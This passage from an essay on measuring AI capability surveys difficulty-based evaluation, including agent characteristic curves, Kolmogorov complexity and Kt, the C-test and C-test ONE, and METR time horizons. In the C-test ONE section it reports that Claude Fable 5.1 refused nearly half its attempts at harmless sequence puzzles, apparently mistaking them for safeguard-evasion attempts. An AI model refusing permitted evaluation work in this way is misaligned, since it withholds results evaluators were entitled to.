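| Flower classification | 419 classifiers | Similarity to flowers of other species | 0.75 | negative |

In the maze test, people had to collect as many dots as possible along a route through a grid. Each person solved 23 mazes. About 13% of people had a normalised generality below zero, which means they tended to do better on the harder mazes. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that some people may have used strategies that suit only certain mazes, such as staying in the middle.

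But with only 23 items, luck could explain much of this. Suppose someone's chance of solving a maze falls steadily from 69% on the easiest to 31% on the hardest of 23 mazes evenly spaced in difficulty. This person's true normalised generality is 0.5, but the test has about a 14% chance of putting it below zero. The average over 496 people is far more reliable than any one person's score, and a mean of 0.31 shows that the difficulty scale did predict success.

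The letter-series test asked for the next letter in 20 series and for a missing letter in 15 others. The difficulty of each series was the complexity of its solution, measured by Levin's Kt. Twelve programs took the test in addition to the 48 people. Two programs built around regular steps through the alphabet had very high capabilities, between 11 and 12, but were less general than most people. They solved some hard series that followed the kind of pattern they were built for, but missed some simple series that followed other patterns. MagicHaskeller, a program that writes other programs and wasn't designed for letter series, was close to the average person in both capability and generality.

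Some of the other programs gave the same letter every time. Most of these had low generality, as they should, but the program that always answered "a" had higher generality because "a" happened to be the solution to a few easy series. With so few items, a program with no ability can look fairly general.

Object recognition had the opposite weakness, with plenty of trials but a narrow range of difficulty. Participants saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second, then chose which of two objects it showed. The data came from 1,472 people, five macaques and six neural networks. People were the most capable and the most general. But when no items are very hard, a highly capable agent solves nearly everything, so its curve can hardly be anything other than a step. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues accept that the design alone may have produced the correlation of 0.92.

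The choice of difficulty scale changed which classifiers ranked as most capable and most general, even though their answers stayed the same. Each classifier sorted 150 iris flowers into three species. On one scale, a flower counted as harder if more of its ten most similar flowers belonged to other species. A neural network was the most capable on this scale, and a type of decision tree was the most general. A second scale used the number of questions that a decision tree needed to classify the flower. On that scale, a linear discriminant (a method that separates the species with straight boundaries) was the most capable, and a support vector machine was the most general.

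In one experiment, ten rats had to tell a new scent from one they had already smelled, with up to 72 scents to remember. Most of the rats' curves were nearly flat, because they made some mistakes with few scents to remember and still got many answers right with dozens. Researchers usually score this task by the number of correct answers before the first mistake, which assumes that a rat does well until its memory is full and then fails. Given the flat curves, it's doubtful that this score measures memory capacity.

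Psychologists have also argued about whether general intelligence matters less among more able people, an idea known as Spearman's law of diminishing returns. In the table above, only the flower classifiers showed anything similar. In *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, Hernandez-Orallo found no such effect among video-game programs or among simple programs on artificial tasks. The evidence also wasn't clear enough to show that the more able programs were more general.

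### Grids for several kinds of difficulty

Using a single curve means assuming that one number captures what makes an item hard. In *Not a Number*, Burnell, Burden and colleagues (2022) propose agent characteristic grids for cases where two features matter and data are sparse. They analysed the results of 68 AI agents on 99 simple tasks from a 2019 competition based on experiments with animals. In each task, the agent had to reach a reward in an open arena. Small and distant rewards are harder to reach, so each grid has reward size on one axis and distance on the other, and the colour of each cell shows the agent's success rate.

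Capability is then the average success rate over all cells with at least one result. As with the area under a curve, a cell with fifty trials counts the same as a cell with two. Leaving out the empty cells can overstate an agent's capability if the testers never tried the hardest combinations.

Two agents in the competition, Sparklemotion and Juohmaru, had similar overall success rates. Juohmaru did well when rewards were large and close, while Sparklemotion's successes followed no clear pattern. When Burnell and colleagues predicted each result from the agent's average success rate, they were wrong 33.6% of the time. They were wrong 20.6% of the time when they also used the reward's size, its distance and whether it was in front of the agent.

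### Do language models fail mostly on hard items?

Capability and generality are most useful if success falls as difficulty rises. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does for 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and transformations of text or data. They estimated difficulty from features such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram, and used a survey to help convert these features into the percentage of people expected to fail.

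Success fell with difficulty for nearly every combination of model and task, but the models weren't fully reliable even on the easiest items. No LLaMA model got 60% right at the lowest difficulty. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to a medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard items, which raises capability without raising generality much.

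These models are now outdated, and the study didn't cover any that reason at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures by newer systems, including OpenAI's first reasoning models, but we can't tell from a collection of examples how common such failures were.

Later studies also find that success falls with difficulty. *RELIC* (2025) gave models a set of grammar rules and asked whether a string of symbols obeyed them. Every model's accuracy fell almost to chance as the grammars and strings got longer, and the same cases were hard for most models. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested how well models understand complicated sentences. Without reasoning, Claude got 99% of the easy questions about the simplest plausible sentences right but only 45% of the hard ones, a difference that a difficulty scale based on the sentences alone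 would miss. On the hardest questions about plausible sentences at complexity level 6, its accuracy rose from 18% to 59% when it could reason first.

People and models often find the same items hard, too. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared them on 160 problems that involve inferring a likely explanation. People averaged 49% on the items that at least three quarters of the models failed, and 85% on the items that at least three quarters solved. The correlation between people's accuracy and the share of models that solved an item was 0.67. This agreement is much stronger than the earlier evidence from automated marking would suggest.

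The relationship is weaker for strong models in mathematics. Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, used 339 questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, for which they had error rates from hundreds of thousands of students. When models could reason at length, students' error rates explained only 18% of the variation between questions in the models' average accuracy. Here is how three leading models of late 2025 did:

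| Model, with reasoning | Score | Rise in error rate for each 10-point rise in students' error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.6% | 3.2 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 93.2% | 1.4 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 0.1 points |

Gemini solved nearly everything, so its curve is almost flat and this exam can't show Gemini's limit. The other two did somewhat worse on questions that students found hard.

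Models with similar scores can also fail in different patterns. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 both scored between 86% and 99% overall. Park and colleagues counted the questions on which each model did worse than the students. With more reasoning, the share of such questions fell by 18 percentage points more among hard questions than among easy ones for GPT-5.1, but by 4 points less for GPT-5.

More reasoning sometimes made models fail easier questions that they could already answer. When GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, reasoned for longer, it stopped answering correctly four of the 204 questions that fewer than 60% of students missed. On one of them it gave the right answer after a short calculation, then made errors in all five of its longer attempts. This loss is small compared with the gains elsewhere, but the study leaves out the exam's easiest questions, where a failure would be most surprising,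 because they have no published error rates.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue et al., 2026) tests models for such failures. If someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is 50 metres away, some models recommend walking because the distance is short. The benchmark has 1,145 questions with traps of this kind, where a plan that sounds sensible can't work. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 12 models tested, avoided the trap only 54.8% of the time, and GPT-5.5 avoided it 45.5% of the time. Models could often supply the missing fact when asked about it separately, so they seem to have known it but not applied it.

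The benchmark shows that even leading models of 2026 failed some questions at the easy end of their curves, but these percentages don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. Wu and colleagues chose questions that a strong model had got wrong, and when the model avoided a trap, they had the question rewritten to hide the trap better. Stronger models have also come out since.

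Such gaps may hardly affect normalised generality. An agent that solves 95% of the items at every difficulty up to 8, and none from 8 to 10, has a normalised generality of 0.91. That looks close to perfect, but the agent would get about fifty out of a thousand easy items wrong.

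## Difficulty as the complexity of the solution

The most capable flower classifier differed between two difficulty scales, so it matters where a scale comes from. If difficulty comes from the complexity of the solution, testers can say how hard a task is before anyone has solved it, which they can't do when they estimate difficulty from other agents' results.

### The shortest program, and the search for it

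The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. Write U for the machine that runs the programs and ℓ(p) for the length of program p. Then

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }.

A million repetitions of "ab" have low complexity because a short loop can print them. A million random letters almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the letters themselves can print them.

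K depends on the machine, since a rule that takes one instruction on one machine may take twenty on another. The difference is never more than the length of an interpreter that lets one machine run the other's programs, but an interpreter can be much longer than the programs in a test. K also can't be computed for every text, because some short programs run for a very long time and Turing showed that we can't always tell whether a program will stop. We can keep finding shorter programs that print the text without being able to prove that we have found the shortest.

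K also ignores time, so a short program that needs a thousand years counts as simple. Leonid Levin's measure Kt adds the logarithm of the number of steps τ(p) that the program takes:

Kt(x) = min { ℓ(p) + log₂ τ(p) : U(p) = x }.

It may seem odd to add a length to the logarithm of a time. The sum comes from the cost of a particular way of searching. Suppose you want a program that prints x and have no idea where to look. You can't finish testing one program before you start the next, because the first one that never stops would hold you up forever. Levin's universal search works in rounds instead:

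1. In round k, run every program of length ℓ up to k for 2^(k−ℓ) steps. A program that is one bit longer gets half as much time.
2. Stop if one of them prints x.
3. Otherwise start round k + 1, in which every program gets twice as long.

An ℓ-bit program that needs τ steps finishes once k reaches ℓ + log₂ τ. With a standard way of encoding programs, round k takes at most 2^k steps, and all the earlier rounds together take at most another 2^k. The search therefore takes roughly 2^ℓ × τ steps, and Kt is the base-2 logarithm of the smallest such number. For example, if the best program has 20 bits and needs 1,000 steps, Kt is about 30 and the search takes on the order of a billion steps. Adding one bit to the program or doubling its running time doubles the number of search steps.

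Unlike K, Kt is computable, because a program that prints the text gives an upper limit, and only a finite number of programs, each with a finite amount of time, could give a lower value.

### Letter series with one defensible answer

José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published the C-test in 1998. It uses letter series like those in IQ tests, and the difficulty of each series is its Kt on a very simple computer. Finding this value for a program of 15 symbols meant running more than two trillion programs.

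A common complaint about such puzzles is that any continuation fits some rule. The C-test therefore includes a series only if all the programs of nearly minimal length continue it in the same way. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, gives the series a, b, b, c, c as one that fails this condition. The next letter is c under the rule "the nth letter n times" but d under the rule "one a, then each letter twice". The two rules are about equally short, so neither answer is clearly right.

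The scoring formula, as Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, gives it, is

I = Σ hᵉ × (share of the series of difficulty h that the agent solves),

where the sum runs over difficulties from 1 to some maximum. If e = 0, every difficulty has the same weight, and the score is the area under the agent characteristic curve. If e = 1, a series of difficulty 5 earns five times as much as one of difficulty 1. That was the scoring rule that put Agent D well ahead of Agent C.

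In preliminary tests on people, success on the C-test fell as difficulty rose and was very low from about difficulty 8, even though the difficulties came from a search through programs that used no data about people. People who did well on the C-test also tended to do well on an IQ test, but this result is less impressive because IQ tests often contain letter series too.

### Universal intelligence and its weights

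Legg and Hutter's measure, which they set out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), uses Kolmogorov complexity to set weights. The agent acts in an environment that gives it observations and rewards, and its score is

Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × (expected reward in environment μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments. An environment with a 10-bit program therefore counts as much as 1,024 environments with 20-bit programs. Like Hibbard, Hernández-Orallo objects to this in the 2014 note, because testers would normally want hard problems to count at least as much as easy ones.

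The choice of machine also matters much more here than for K itself. Switching machines changes K by a limited amount, which is minor when K is large. But this formula gives most of the weight to environments with a small K, and making a program 10 bits shorter multiplies its environment's weight by about a thousand. One can get almost any set of weights by choosing the machine.

The way programs are encoded also affects the weights. If there is only one program of each length, the total weight of all environments with programs of a given length halves with every added bit. If programs consist of 4-bit characters, with one character reserved to mark the end, the note's formula implies that this total halves about every 43 bits. With 12-bit characters it halves about every 34,000 bits, so all lengths would count almost equally in any realistic test.

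A more basic problem is that a complicated environment can be easy. A huge maze may take a long program to describe, but keeping your right hand on the wall will get you out of many mazes. This problem doesn't arise in the C-test, because the program that generates the series is also the solution.

### Two weights in every score

The 2014 note shows that any weighted average over tasks can be split into two parts:

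score = Σ w(h) × [ Σ p(μ|h) × (result on task μ) ].

The outer sum runs over difficulties h, and the inner sum runs over the tasks μ of difficulty h. The weight of difficulty h is w(h), and p(μ|h) is the share of task μ among tasks of that difficulty. Legg and Hutter's formula sets both at once, while the C-test sets them separately, with w(h) = hᵉ and an equal share for every series of the same difficulty.

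The note then defines a task's difficulty as the length of its shortest acceptable policy, which measures the complexity of the solution rather than that of the environment. A policy is a program for acting in a task, and it is acceptable if its expected result, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least 1 − ε, where ε is the tolerance.

The tolerance can greatly affect a task's difficulty. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) discusses a task in which a dolphin called Talon had to choose which of two panels had fewer dots. One solution is to count the dots, but a program can also pick random points on each panel and choose the panel where fewer of them land on a dot. This works 87% of the time with 100 points per panel and 75% of the time with 10. Many studies accept 80% as success, so an agent can pass without being able to count. A stricter standard might require a longer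 program, which would make the task harder.

The definition also requires tasks with many versions. If the tester always showed the same two panels, the shortest policy would be "choose left", however many dots they contained. So the complexity of a single item's solution means little unless the item belongs to a larger set that one procedure has to solve.

### When the total is finite without difficulty weights

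Legg and Hutter's weights shrink quickly enough to keep the total finite. If difficulty is defined as the length of the shortest acceptable policy, the total is finite even when every difficulty has a weight of 1. This is because an agent is itself a program of some length L, say 80 bits. If it performs acceptably on a task, the shortest acceptable policy for that task can't be longer than L, so the task's difficulty is at most L. The agent therefore fails every task of difficulty above L, so its curve is zero from there on and the total is finite.

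This guarantee means little for current AI models. A model with 14 billion 4-bit parameters is 56 billion bits long, so its curve could in principle extend to that difficulty. Hernández-Orallo suggests that a maximum difficulty of about 200 would be enough in practice, because searching through policies of 200 bits without prior knowledge is already extremely hard.

Even without the difficulty weights, someone has to decide which tasks to include at each difficulty, and in what proportions. Those proportions can change an agent's success rate, as with the logic puzzles and grammar questions.

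The C-test could give equal shares to all series of the same difficulty because there are only finitely many programs of each length. But infinitely many interactive tasks can have solutions of the same length, and infinitely many equal shares cannot add up to 100%. The 2014 note discusses two options, neither of which is obviously right. One is to use Legg and Hutter's weights within each difficulty, which makes the result depend on the machine again. The other is to choose among policies of a given length with equal probability, and then choose a task that the policy solves.

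The proof also fails if difficulty includes running time, as it does in Kt. A short program that runs for long enough can solve tasks of any difficulty. For example, a 100-bit program might need 2⁵⁰ steps for one task and 2⁵⁰⁰ for another. If no better program exists for either, their difficulties are 150 and 600, and the same agent solves both. Its curve may never reach zero, so testers need weights that shrink as difficulty rises, a maximum difficulty, or a time limit. With a limit of T steps, an agent of length L cannot solve tasks of difficulty above L + log₂ T.

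A few researchers tried interactive tests based on these ideas. In *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2011) tested Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from rewards, in randomly generated environments, with simpler ones more likely. They concluded that this kind of general evaluation was feasible. For a master's thesis, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, Insa Cabrera (2011) gave the same tests to people and to Q-learning to check whether the difference in scores matched the real difference in intelligence. The thesis proposes changes to how the tests handle complexity and to the reliability of the results. The 2014 note describes the results of such tests as limited.

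### C-test ONE: programs in plain English

In October 2026, Hernández-Orallo published C-test ONE, a new version of the C-test. It uses a language model as the machine and English phrases as the programs. For example, the sequence "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro" has the short program "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". The simple computer in the original test had no geographic information, so a program for it would have had to list every country.

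The length of a phrase in bits is −log₂ of the probability that the language model gives it, so a phrase with a probability of 1 in 1,024 costs 10 bits. Ordinary, predictable phrases are cheap. The probability also takes into account the terms that the test-taker can see, because a hint needs to supply only what those terms don't already show. The difficulty of an item is the smallest value of

(cost of a hint in bits) + log₂ (number of tokens the model generates),

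over the hints that let the model continue the sequence correctly. (A token is a word or part of a word.) If the model can continue the sequence without help, the hint costs nothing and only the second term remains.

The main reference machine was Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. Another model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, invented the sequences and ran most of the checks:

| Stage | What an item needs to pass | Items left |
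|---|---|---|
| Generated | Gemini invents a rule and its sequence | 151 |
| Valid | Gemini gets the same sequence each time it follows the rule | 107 |
| Unquestionable | The checks find no rule of similar cost that fits the visible terms but continues differently | 71 |
| Certified | Qwen3-14B continues the sequence correctly with some hint, or with none | 51 |

Because the examiner starts from the rule, a weak model can set problems that much stronger models fail to solve. Similarly, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard.

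One item cycles through Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week. It begins "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday", and the test-taker sees 13 terms, including four tastes. The next term is "umami", the fifth taste. Qwen3-14B failed without a hint and with the hint "basic tastes", but succeeded with "5 basic tastes". The item's difficulty is therefore 41.8 bits, of which 31.6 come from the successful hint and 10.2 from the 1,184 tokens the model generated.

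The simplest rule for the whole sequence has a complexity of 131.5 bits, and a rival rule disqualifies an item if it is at most 20.6 bits more complex. After five terms, repeating those terms forever was simple enough to be a rival. After 13 terms, the simplest rival that the checks found had a complexity of 165 bits, so the item passed.

This item probably has more than one defensible answer. The most common wrong answer went back to "sweet" after the fourth taste. Adding the word "four" before "basic tastes" in the rule that takes the fewest bits would produce that continuation, and would probably add much less than 20.6 bits. The search for rivals relies on another model to propose them, and it seems to have missed this wording.

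A later check found three other certified items with a simpler reading. In one, the visible terms spelled "Mary had a little lamb", and the models continued the nursery rhyme instead of the intended pattern. Hernández-Orallo suggests treating the reference machine's unaided answer as a possible rival. That would also have flagged the tastes item, since Qwen3-14B returned to "sweet" without a hint.

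### What twelve models solved

Twelve models took the test, from the tiny Qwen2.5-1.5B to GPT-5.6 Sol. Each had three attempts at every item and had to give the next five terms, all of them correct. Success fell steadily as difficulty rose:

| Difficulty in bits | Items | Success, all twelve models | Success, six strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
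| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

The rank correlation between an item's difficulty and the models' average success on it was −0.79, with a 95% interval from −0.87 to −0.67. This is a strong result, given that the difficulties came from a single small model and did not use the answers of any model under test.

But cruder measures did almost as well. The number of characters in the rule with the lowest Kt had a correlation of −0.70 with success, and the part of Kt that comes from the hint, without running time, had a correlation of −0.78. Running time distinguishes Kt from simpler measures of length, but it made almost no difference here. Hernández-Orallo keeps it for theoretical reasons and expects it to matter more in tasks that need far more reasoning. Those tasks would need a very large amount of reasoning, since even a million tokens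 add only 20 bits.

A model's ability is the difficulty at which its fitted success rate is 50%, which is 143 bits for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Ten of the models also have a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.76. The ordinary correlation was 0.87, but with only ten models its 95% interval runs from 0.53 to 0.97. The ten range from small, cheap models to some of the best of 2026, and most reasonable tests would rank such a mixed group in roughly the same order.

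The test is meant to have room for models stronger than any that exist. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the twelve, had a fitted success rate below one third from 190 bits upwards, and the hardest item is at 380 bits. But only ten items lie in this range, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of them on most of its attempts. With so few items, its true rate of solving them could be anywhere from 3% to 56%. On seven of the ten, all six of the strongest models failed most of their attempts, so some items do seem to be too hard for them, but the test can't yet measure by how much.

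Refusals make it harder to compare the strongest models. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 100 of its 213 attempts at the 71 unquestionable items, perhaps because the cryptic sequences looked like attempts to get around its safeguards. The main results therefore use a version that passes refused requests to another model, and that other model gave about two fifths of the answers. Refusals by the Claude models were concentrated on hard items. The correlation is −0.79 whether the missing answers are counted as failures or left out, but we can't tell from this test how Fable 5.1 itself compares with GPT-5.6 Sol.

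### How much depends on the reference machine

Hernández-Orallo repeated the analysis with two other reference machines:

| Reference machine | Certified items | Correlation between difficulty and success | Hardest item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 51 | −0.79 | 380 bits |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 38 | −0.72 | 187 bits |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | −0.53 | 190 bits |

The difficulty of a single item can change a lot from one model to another. One item has a difficulty of 12 bits with Qwen3-14B and 103 with Phi-4-reasoning, while another has 97 with Qwen3-14B and 12 with Phi-4-reasoning. The item about tastes rises from 42 bits to 75 with Qwen3-8B, and Phi-4-reasoning couldn't certify it.

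Hernández-Orallo replies that complexity is always relative to a machine, and that a language model is at least a meaningful choice because it contains much of human culture. He also points out that the three machines rank the twelve models almost identically, with rank correlations from 0.92 to 0.99. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three analyses use the same answers to overlapping sets of items, and a model that solves more items will usually get a higher ability regardless of their difficulty. In the Rasch model, too, the ranking depends only on the number of successes when everyone takes the same items.

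The hardest items might be hard only for Qwen3-14B. If it can't reproduce a list that an item depends on, the hint has to spell the list out, which makes the item look difficult even if stronger models have memorized the list. This seems to have happened with two of the ten items above 190 bits, because the six strongest models solved those two on 61% and 78% of their attempts. They mostly failed the other eight, so gaps in what Qwen3-14B has memorized can't be the whole explanation.

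Using several reference machines should help. Taking the lowest difficulty that any of the three machines gives for each item increases the number of certified items to 62 and leaves the correlation with success at −0.79. It doesn't help with the ten hardest items, because only Qwen3-14B could certify them.

Searching longer for hints can only lower the estimated difficulties, and it did so for both items whose estimates seemed too high. Estimates that are too low are harder to fix. Suppose an item's rule is to apply a standard cryptographic scrambling function to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. The rule is short and quick to run, so Kt is low, but the output looks random and gives the test-taker almost no clue to the rule. C-test ONE avoids such items only because its reference machine can't compute these functions internally. One could discard items that have a low Kt and that nobody solves,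 but Hernández-Orallo argues that this would bring back the dependence on other agents' results that the test was designed to avoid.

### Few items, and only sequences

The small number of items is the easiest weakness to fix. He estimates that generating 100 valid items and measuring their difficulty with one reference machine takes about 45 hours on a modest graphics processor, and that the Gemini calls cost about $140. Doubling the number of items would make the results for the strongest models much more precise.

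The restriction to sequences is a deeper limit. Hernández-Orallo presents the test as a first step and suggests small games as a next one, with difficulty based on the complexity of a winning strategy rather than of the game. He also acknowledges that the items are in English and lean towards Western culture, though one could adapt the models to another language.

Even a test made only of sequences has to balance different skills. The generator is designed to produce a spread of items that need up to three pieces of remembered knowledge, such as the order of the planets, and up to seven operations, such as reversing a word or adding up digits. Models did especially badly on items that needed many operations and little knowledge. Seven of the ten items above 190 bits need five or more operations. A version with more obscure knowledge and fewer operations at the same difficulties could therefore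 give the same models different ability scores, and the formula for Kt doesn't determine which version is right.

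## Difficulty as human working time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Its scores are therefore in minutes and hours, which are easier to interpret than a difficulty of 143 bits. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent has an even chance of completing. It isn't the time the agent spends working, since agents that succeed usually finish several times faster than people do.

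### Fitting the curve and reading it

Write t for the human time of a task and h for the agent's 50% horizon. The agent's chance of success is

P = σ(β(log h − log t)).

The formula resembles the two-parameter model, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. But the difficulties come from human working times, so an agent's horizon doesn't depend on which other agents took the test. The slope β also belongs to the agent rather than the item, so the formula is an agent characteristic curve on a logarithmic difficulty scale.

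Solving for t gives the horizon at any reliability threshold p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

At 50% the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is h. At 80% the bracket equals 1/4.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5. Setting 137 × (1/4)^(1/β) equal to 25 gives a β of about 0.81. With this β, the model predicts that GPT-5 completes 94% of five-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. Each doubling of human time cuts GPT-5's odds of success by 43%.

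A 50% chance of success on two-hour tasks could mean that GPT-5 solves half of them every time, or that it solves each of them half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a mix of the two. On tasks that take people from 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

A few failures on very short tasks can distort the whole curve. The formula predicts near-certain success on these tasks, so the fit has to flatten the curve to account for a failure. METR (2026) tested this by changing every failure of Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. The model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline score, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though its record had only improved. Giving all agents the same slope largely avoids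 this problem, and it also predicted results on unseen tasks better than any other curve METR tried.

### Whose working time?

The original test had 170 tasks. The easiest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, took people a few seconds. One of the hardest, speeding up a program that simulates trades, took eight hours.

METR hired contractors to attempt most of the longer tasks, in the same environment as the AI agents. The contractors were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR paid them bonuses for succeeding and for being fast. Its own staff did the shortest tasks, using a program that timed them to the second. Altogether, people spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts.

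METR calculates a task's human time as the geometric mean of the durations of successful attempts. If one person took 30 minutes and another took two hours, the task counts as one hour. When METR had no usable attempts, it relied on estimates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR did this for 29% of the 228 tasks in its later suite.

These times are noisy. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true time, and that 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four. Leaving out failed attempts also makes tasks look shorter than they are, since people who would have needed a very long time often gave up. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling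 time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

How well the person knows the project matters more. Kwa and colleagues gave some real problems from METR's own code to both contractors and the code's maintainers. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, and their times fitted AI models' success better than the maintainers' did. A horizon of 137 minutes might therefore correspond to only 8 to 27 minutes of an experienced maintainer's work. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours.

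### Weights for families of similar tasks

Many of METR's tasks come in families, such as making crosswords of different sizes. Agents tend to do about equally well on tasks in the same family, so 16 crosswords provide much less information than 16 unrelated tasks. Kwa and colleagues therefore give each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n. The family's total weight is then √n, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a single unrelated task, not 16 times.

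This is a compromise between counting all tasks equally and counting all families equally. Suppose a test has 16 two-hour tasks from one family, all of which an agent solves, and four unrelated two-hour tasks, all of which it fails.

| Weight of each task | Total weight of the family of 16 | Total weight of the other four | Agent's weighted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| 1/√n | 4 | 4 | 50% |
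| 1/n | 1 | 4 | 20% |

Based on these tasks alone, the agent's 50% horizon is two hours under METR's rule, longer if all tasks are weighted equally, and shorter if all families are weighted equally. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the choice depends on what one wants to predict. Equal task weights suit predictions about a task drawn at random from a similar collection, and equal family weights suit predictions about a family drawn at random. METR's rule lies between the two, and the human times are no help in choosing among the three.

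If all agents have the same slope and attempt the same tasks, the formula works like the Rasch model, so the human times affect the spacing between agents' horizons but not their order. The order is that of the agents' weighted success rates, which the family weights can change. (METR's published horizons allow each agent its own slope, so their order can differ somewhat from this.)

Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis with and without the family weights, while also varying a technical setting of the fit, and found that the growth trend was not sensitive to these choices. They don't report the effect on each model's horizon. The horizons could have changed without affecting the trend, because doubling every horizon would leave the doubling time the same.

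The mix of tasks can matter a lot for a single model. When METR left out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, most 50% horizons changed by no more than 10%. But the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about 7, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of long machine-learning tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian replace the weights with a statistical model in which each family can be harder or easier than its human times suggest. The more alike the results within a family, the less each additional task counts. On all 12 measures they used, this model predicted results on unseen families better than their baseline, a version of METR's model with a shared slope. It removes the need to pick a formula like 1/√n, but someone still has to decide which families to write, and the 79 families in METR's suite are mostly about software.

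### A hundredfold gap between domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of work, including mathematics contests, science questions, video understanding and computer use. Horizons grew exponentially in other domains too, but their lengths differed greatly. In computer use, where an agent operates ordinary programs through the screen, horizons were roughly a hundred times shorter than in software. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

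A factor of 100 is between six and seven doublings, or nearly four years of progress at the average rate from 2019 to early 2025 of one doubling every seven months. An hour of human work in one domain can therefore be far harder for AI than an hour in another, and a combined horizon depends on the mix of domains.

For example, suppose an agent has a horizon of 100 minutes in software and one minute in computer use, and β is 1 in both:

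| Share of software tasks at every length | Length at which the agent succeeds on half of the tasks |
|---|---|
| 75% | 51 minutes |
| 50% | 10 minutes |
| 25% | 2 minutes |

All three rows describe the same agent and use the same human times. The shares are domain weights, and they change the score by a factor of about 26.

A model's time horizon can differ even between two programming tests. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's approach to the WeirdML benchmark and gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 38 hours, three times its horizon on METR's suite. But horizons doubled every few months on both tests, so the growth rate may carry over between tests better than the horizons themselves.

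In some domains, human time may not be a useful measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak correlation between human time and AI success on video tasks, and that a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A horizon is then hard to interpret, because if an agent succeeds about as often on ten-hour tasks as on ten-minute ones, a small change in its success rate can move the horizon by hours.

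### Measuring longer horizons

By 2026 METR's suite was almost too easy to measure the best models, because it had few long tasks and none over 30 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues therefore tested models on new, harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of press coverage of the results, reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

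When horizons grow exponentially, a task suite quickly becomes too easy, and each replacement costs more because people have to do longer tasks. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work, more than all the human attempts in the original study took. People also fail long tasks more often. Kwa and colleagues found that success rates on the longer tasks were often below 50%, which makes the human times less reliable for the tasks needed to measure the best models.

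Another difficulty is that a computer often can't check whether someone has done a long, realistic piece of work well. METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment, and Newsroom America gives some of the results. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at designing tests, and METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. But Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

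The exponential trend therefore describes work with a clear measure of success. OpenAI likewise reported in November that its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on the tasks in METR's original suite, which are easier to do and to check.

### Do agents have a half-life?

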